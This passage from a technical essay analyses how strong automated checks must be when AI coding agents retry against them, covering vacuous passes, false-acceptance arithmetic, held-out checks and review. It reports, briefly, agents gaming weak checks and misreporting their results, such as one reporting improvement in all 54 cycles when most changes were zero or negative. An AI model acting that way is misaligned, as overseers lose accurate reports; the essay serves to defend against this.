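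Whether this matters depends on the task. Any valid proof of the right statement is enough to establish that a theorem is true. But when the task is to check a written argument, a loop that retries until Lean accepts a translation can repair the argument's mistakes along the way, and the accepted translation will not show them. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but this is a worst-case result and does not measure how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

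### Exact comparison with an original

Some tasks need no written specification because a finished example exists. In October 2026, 404 Media and TechSpot reported on hobbyists who use AI to rebuild the source code of video games from the finished programs. TechSpot noted that the work suits AI agents because software can compare the result with the original.

In the strictest version of this check, the rebuilt source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original program. The two programs then behave identically on every input. The agent can retry as often as it likes and read every mismatch, because the only way to pass is to reproduce the original. This works only if the team has the right compiler and settings, and it reproduces the original's bugs too. The check also doesn't constrain the source code's names, comments and organisation, since these need not affect the compiled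 bytes. An agent could therefore pass with code that no person can follow, which would defeat the purpose for someone who wanted to understand the game.

Most software has no original to match byte for byte. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes one such case, a C compiler, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and two correct compilers can produce different instructions for the same program, so Carlini had to check what the compiled programs did. Sixteen Claude agents worked against test suites over nearly 2,000 sessions and wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could build Linux.

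Linux was hard to use as a test, because a failure did not show which of its many files the new compiler had compiled wrongly. Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, build a random selection of most of the files and the agents' compiler build the rest. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had built, but if it failed, the agents could narrow the search. GCC thus served as a trusted reference without the two compilers having to produce identical output.

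The tests mostly checked whether compiled programs worked, not how fast they ran. Carlini reports that the agents' compiler, with all its optimisations on, produced slower code than GCC with its optimisations off. The agents' compiler also relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on some processors, because its own code for that stage was too large. Carlini warns that the check must be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem.

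### Vacuous passes in hardware verification

Chip designers faced the problem of empty proofs long before language models existed. They use model checkers, programs that examine every possible behaviour of a design and report whether a formal rule always holds. A rule might require that every request a device sends eventually receives a reply. If a design mistake prevents the device from ever sending a request, the rule holds because no request goes unanswered, and the model checker reports a pass even if the reply circuit is broken.

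*Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 1997) calls this a vacuous pass. It reports that typically 20% of rules passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the rule or the model of the design's surroundings.

They detect these passes by changing the rule. In the example, the tester replaces "it eventually receives a reply" with a condition that can never be met. If the altered rule still passes, the part about replies made no difference, so the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker returns an example of the device sending a request, which shows that the original rule was tested on at least one request.

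The same method catches the sorting function that returns an empty list. The specification requires the first number in every pair of neighbours to be no larger than the second. If the tester replaces that comparison with "false", the function still passes, because an empty list has no neighbours. But the method doesn't catch a function that returns 0, 0, 0. Its output has neighbours, so it fails the altered specification, and the original pass was not vacuous. This function passed because the specification omits a requirement, which the method can't detect because it only changes requirements already in the specification.

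A pass is also meaningless if the check did not run. The system Xu studied recorded skipped checks as passes, so its checks could catch at most about 84% of broken builds, however good they became. Xu recommends recording "passed" and "did not run" as different results, which would also keep a retry loop from stopping on a check that never ran.

### What the specification leaves free

Even the last specification in the sorting table, which allows only the correct output, does not cover how the function produces it. It sets no limit on time or memory, and it does not forbid the function from sending a copy of the list elsewhere. A team can add such requirements, but it has to think of each one and find a way to state it formally.

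A perfect check removes every candidate that violates the specification but does not distinguish among the rest. Faults that the specification does not cover can be more common among the accepted functions than among those the generator writes. For example, simple sorting methods tend to be slow on long lists but easy to prove correct. Suppose the generator writes slow and fast functions equally often, and completes a valid proof for 40% of the slow ones and 5% of the fast ones. Then 89% of the accepted functions are slow, even though all of them sort correctly and the checker has made no mistake.

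## How strong is strong enough for a given number of retries

Few teams can write a complete formal specification, so most retry loops rely on checks that accept some wrong outputs. A team then has to decide how low the false acceptance rate (f) must be and whether it can show that its check's rate is that low.

### From a tolerable error rate to a required f

Suppose a team can tolerate an accepted error share of d on tasks with a known solve rate p. The ratio of accepted wrong outputs to accepted correct ones, which is ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t), can then be at most d/(1 − d). This gives the requirement for the check:

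f ≤ (d/(1 − d)) × tp/(1 − p)

The formula does not include the retry cap N, because independent retries on a task with fixed rates don't change the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. But if p is zero, the formula allows no false acceptances. A team that cannot rule out unsolvable tasks should instead limit the per-task risk to some value r. Each independent attempt adds at most f to that risk, so keeping Nf at or below r is enough.

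A team can start choosing r by deciding how many accepted errors it could tolerate. If it makes 1,000 critical changes a year and sets r at 0.1%, it should expect at most one accepted error a year. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) uses similar arithmetic to defend a requirement that aircraft computers have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

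The table shows three cases with t = 100%, assuming that each attempt takes ten minutes of computing and a person needs 15 minutes to judge each accepted output. The cost figures for the critical change are calculated for a team that samples candidates from tasks with a 30% solve rate.

| | Low-stakes script | Routine change | Critical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | d = 5% | d = 1% | r = 0.1% with N = 20 |
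| Solve rate | 50% | 30% | Possibly zero |
| Highest acceptable f | 5.3% | 0.43% | 0.005% |
| Wrong candidates needed, with none accepted | 57 | About 700 | 60,000 |
| Attempts needed to produce them | 114 | 1,000 | About 86,000 |
| Accepted outputs to review | 57 | 300 | About 26,000 |
| Computing time on one machine | 19 hours | 1 week | 20 months |
| Review time | 14 hours | 75 hours | 6,400 hours |

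The 3/n bound gives the number of wrong candidates. People need to review only the accepted outputs, because every rejected candidate is wrong when t is 100%. For the critical change, 100 machines would finish the computing in six days, but the reviewing would still take one person more than three years. The reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate, because if they called one correct output in 1,000 wrong, they would report about 26 false acceptances, and the measurement allows none.

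Many existing test suites would fail even the easiest of these requirements. The audits of SWE-bench Verified imply that its tests accept between 24% and 44% of wrong patches, while the low-stakes script allows only 5.3%. A better generator relaxes the requirement. If 90% of its attempts are correct instead of 50%, the same 5% limit allows the tests to accept up to 47% of wrong patches, and SWE-bench Verified's tests would be good enough.

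This allowance disappears on harder tasks. An f of 0.43% just meets the requirement for the routine change, where the solve rate is 30% and 1% of accepted outputs are wrong. With the same check, 30% of accepted outputs are wrong on a task with a 1% solve rate. A team should therefore calculate the f it needs from the hardest tasks it gives the loop, not from the average task.

### Limits of testing for rare failures

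Aircraft engineers face a much more extreme version of the critical case. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing a single copy until it failed once would take about 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

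Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement does not help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli examine, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. A team that repairs its check whenever a wrong output gets through should expect the same pattern.

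Butler and Finelli describe one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and tests that take a tenth of a second, engineers could check the same requirement in 16 days. Many retry loops resemble this exception, because a team that uses the loop only a few times a day can still run the check on thousands of stored candidates overnight. An f of 0.005% is also a far weaker requirement than one failure in a billion flights. Finding out which accepted outputs are wrong is harder, and Butler and Finelli also warn that judging a program's answer often takes longer than producing it.

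Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the subject after two decades of cheaper computing. They say that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, so the main doubt is now whether the test program and the test oracle are trustworthy. For example, the test program that Sion and April used called every test without arguments, and more runs would not have corrected its results.

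They also argue that testing has no fixed numerical limit. What a team can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence it wants. For the critical change, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of wrong candidates needed for the test from 60,000 to about 92,000.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence about the future than people may expect. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini show that if a system has run for some period without failing, and nobody has any other evidence about it, it has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, if a loop produces 700 wrong candidates a week and the check rejects all of them in the first week, it has an even chance of accepting at least one in the second.

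Other evidence can justify more confidence, but usually only a little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n projects, the chance of success in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming that the projects are comparable and there is no earlier evidence. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a team that changes its check needs to retest it.

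### Estimating mistakes that have not appeared yet

Software testers have another way to estimate what they have missed. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a survey of species, in which a biologist who keeps seeing new species can infer that many remain unseen. If no input has revealed a bug so far, the chance that the next input reveals one is at most the chance that it does something new, such as reaching code no earlier input reached.

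The standard estimate, called Good-Turing, counts the pieces of code that exactly one input has reached and divides by the number of inputs. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth input follows a long path through about 1,000 new pieces of code, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the standard method's.

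A team could use the same idea on wrong candidates. Suppose it sorts 600 of them by kind of mistake, and 12 of the kinds appear only once. The next wrong candidate then has about a 2% chance (12/600) of making a new kind of mistake. If the team has repaired its check to reject every known kind, only a new kind can get through, so f is at most about 2%. Unlike the 3/n bound, this estimate needs no fresh candidates after the repair. But it assumes that people sorted the mistakes sensibly and that the repaired check catches every example of each known kind.

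### Why adaptive retries break these calculations

Butler and Finelli assume a constant chance of failure per input. Littlewood and Strigini assume that tests resemble real use and that the failure rate stays the same. The fuzzing estimates require the chance of generating each kind of input to stay nearly constant. None of these assumptions holds if a generator learns from rejections, because its later candidates differ from its earlier ones.

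Fuzzing shows how large the resulting error can be. Greybox fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and make variations of it, much as a coding agent revises a program after reading an error message. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reports that risk estimates designed for non-adaptive fuzzing are systematically far too low for greybox fuzzers, because the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the run. An engineer who trusted these estimates might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

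Corrections for this effect are still crude. When Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for greybox fuzzing, one was too low by a factor of at least 100 on all eight programs. The other two were too high, typically by a factor of 10 to 100. *STADS* reports that the effect is greatest early in a run and shrinks as discoveries slow down, but a loop with 20 attempts may never get past the early stage.

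Small increases in f add up quickly. If f starts at 0.005% and each rejection raises it by a tenth, the bound on the per-task risk after 20 attempts is 0.29%, nearly three times the limit for the critical change. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests measuring this kind of bias during a run by comparing predictions with outcomes. For a retry loop, a team could use the first attempts to predict the number of false acceptances on later attempts, then count how many occur.

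A team can avoid assuming a constant f by measuring complete runs of the loop, with the same feedback and retry cap it will use in practice. By the 3/n bound, 3,000 runs on different tasks without an accepted error would show that the per-task risk is below 0.1%. If a tenth of the tasks are unsolvable and the rest have a 30% solve rate, this takes about 15,000 attempts and 2,700 reviews, or 675 hours of reviewing. The Nf rule requires 6,400 hours because it allows for every task being unsolvable, while complete runs reflect the real mix. The result no longer applies if the team changes the generator, the cap or the feedback.

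### Ways to reduce the risk without a stronger check

A team whose check falls short can change other parts of the process.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower retry cap | N | Correct outputs that later attempts would have produced |
| Abstaining after repeated failure | The number of attempts on tasks where p is near zero | People have to finish those tasks |
| Reviewing outputs that took many attempts | f, for those outputs only | Review time |
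| Final held-out check, used once | Multiplies the per-task risk by the share of accepted errors that this check misses | Separate tests, and some lost correct outputs |
| Reviewing a random sample | f, for the sampled outputs only | Review time |
| Limited deployment with rollback | The harm from each accepted error | Slower release and constant monitoring |

**Retry caps.** Suppose a team runs the loop on 1,000 tasks using the check from the routine case, which has an f of 0.43%. The solve rate is 30% on 900 of the tasks, the other 100 are unsolvable, and retries are independent.

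| Retry cap (N) | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 745 | 9.7 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 867 | 13.0 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 890 | 17.3 | 1.9% |

The check meets the 1% limit on the 900 solvable tasks, but with the unsolvable tasks included, the overall share of wrong outputs exceeds the limit at every cap. Lowering the cap from 20 to 10 avoids about four wrong outputs and loses 23 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong output does more than 5.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Lowering it again to 5 is worthwhile only if that ratio is above 37.

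If the check gives a score, the team can also set the pass mark according to the cap on attempts. In Iyengar's study, a model judge scored a coding agent's patches. With one attempt, requiring a score of at least 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent could not try again. The best plan used no judge for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two and a stricter one for four or more. That plan maximises correct outputs, so a team that also counts the harm from wrong ones would need stricter pass marks.

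**Abstaining.** In the same example, a tenth of all tasks are unsolvable, but these make up about 80% of the tasks still unfinished after ten rejections. If the decision to abstain depends only on the number of failed attempts, abstaining is the same as having a cap. It is more useful when the loop has other evidence, such as an agent's report that two tests contradict each other.

Agents do not reliably give up on their own. Jarmak cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 runs, in which one model submitted an answer every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. Jarmak also cites an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. The stopping rule should therefore rely on evidence from outside the agent.

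Jarmak also recommends retrying only when a failure has produced new outside evidence, such as a compiler message. This avoids pointless repetition and may raise the solve rate, but it makes every retry adaptive, so the Nf rule no longer applies. A team has to either choose between more useful retries and a simpler guarantee, or measure complete runs.

A team can treat many attempts as a warning and review any output accepted after the tenth. With a cap of 20, the loop accepts about 28 such outputs, and 16% of them are wrong, compared with 1.5% of those it accepts earlier. Reviewing these 28 takes about seven hours. If the reviewer judges them correctly, the team avoids the same four errors as with a cap of 10 but keeps the 23 correct outputs. Where reviewers are available, this is better than the lower cap, but it gives little protection against an agent that cheats on its first attempt.

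A team can limit the risk from retries by running a held-out check once, at the end, and ending the run if the output fails. If this check misses a share g of the wrong outputs that pass the loop's ordinary check, the per-task risk is at most g, however many retries came before. This is true even if feedback drives the ordinary check's f up to 100%, provided that the generator learns nothing about the held-out check and the team measures g on outputs from the real loop.

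Using the held-out check only once matters most when the ordinary check is weak. Suppose the task is unsolvable, the cap is 20 attempts, f is 44% and g is 10%. The ordinary check will almost certainly accept a wrong answer, so with a single final check the risk is 10%. If failing the final check instead sends the loop back for more attempts, the risk is 59%, because the loop then retries against both checks.

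Sion and April propose a compromise in which a separate verifier gives the builder an example that exposes the fault, without showing the builder the test. The builder then has a fixed number of rounds to repair the code. The examples still reveal something about the tests, so a team that wants the guarantee above needs another set of tests for the final run.

For a long chain of loops, a final check on the whole change is also far more practical than relying on the check at each step. If a change takes 50 steps, each capped at 20 attempts, and the total risk has to stay below 0.1%, the Nf rule requires an f of 0.0001% at every step. Showing that a check meets this limit would take three million wrong candidates.

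If people review a random tenth of accepted outputs, they can remove at most about a tenth of the errors. The review is more useful for estimating the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen outputs, that share is probably below 1%. Repeating the review shows whether the share has risen, for instance after a new model replaces the old one.

Releasing a change to a few users first, and rolling it back if something goes wrong, leaves the number of accepted errors the same but makes each one less harmful. Reducing the ratio of harm to benefit (c) from 20 to 1 raises the share of errors at which another attempt stops being worthwhile, 1/(1 + c), from 4.8% to 50%. But this works only if somebody notices the error and the team can reverse its effects, and rolling back the code does not recover leaked data.

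Rollback can also stop an error from spreading through a chain of steps. Zhao and colleagues calculate how often to check a chain when a failed check sends the agent back to the last good point. If each step fails with a small probability ε and a check takes as much work as v steps, the best interval is roughly √(v/ε) steps. For GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with a 4.9% error rate per step and a check equivalent to 0.874 steps, the best interval was four steps. With checks at that interval, 1 chain in 100 failed, and each chain took about 25 model calls. Without checks, 49 of 100 chains failed in a separate test. The check in this experiment was an exact calculation, so a test suite with gaps would do worse.

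### Waiting for better checks or fixing errors later

Some developers argue that a loop should run freely only against a nearly perfect check. Carlini drew that lesson from a C compiler written by Claude agents, and Stroebl and colleagues want verification to become a research field with its own benchmarks. Huntley's Ralph loop, by contrast, accepts flawed code and relies on later passes to find and repair it.

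The relaxed view is right for work like the low-stakes script. Testing whether the check meets the requirement takes less than a day of computing and two working days of reviewing, and the author will probably notice a bad result. Making the check nearly perfect would take more effort than dealing with the errors it prevented.

The view is weaker when it depends on errors being easy to detect. If an automated method can find them with little effort after acceptance, the team can usually run it before acceptance and lower f. The remaining errors appear only in real use, and the loop tends to select those that its tests miss. Users may report a wrong total on a screen within an hour, but a missing permission check may go unreported until an attacker finds it.

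The stricter view is therefore more convincing for code that handles payments, permissions or data deletion. A team writing such code can still use retries without a perfect check if it allows only a few attempts, runs a held-out check once and has a person review every accepted change. It should not allow hundreds of retries merely because the tests have looked reliable so far.

### What standards require

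Older safety standards give only limited help in putting a number on how strong a check must be. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at its strictest safety level, but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the standard's users still did not agree on what following its recommended practices shows about a system's reliability.

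The aviation guidance DO-178C requires more verification, and more independence between builders and verifiers, for more critical software. Littlewood and Strigini criticised its predecessor, DO-178B, for demanding very low failure rates and then accepting other evidence because nobody could prove that software met them.

Two 2026 works give guidance for AI-written code but leave the acceptance level to each team. Jarmak advises teams to measure their own systems instead of adopting a threshold someone else has reported. Sion and April propose a "Verification Contract", which a person approves before the agent starts work. It lists what the software must guarantee and what evidence each guarantee needs. For example, to show that users can read only their own documents, the tests might have to kill every mutant of the permission checks. A person makes the final decision from a report that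 also lists what nobody has verified. Sion and April reject a single trust score because there is no empirical basis for combining different kinds of evidence.

A team could add its own numbers to such a contract, including the permitted risk, the retry cap and the highest acceptable f. It should also record the generator and feedback it used to measure them.
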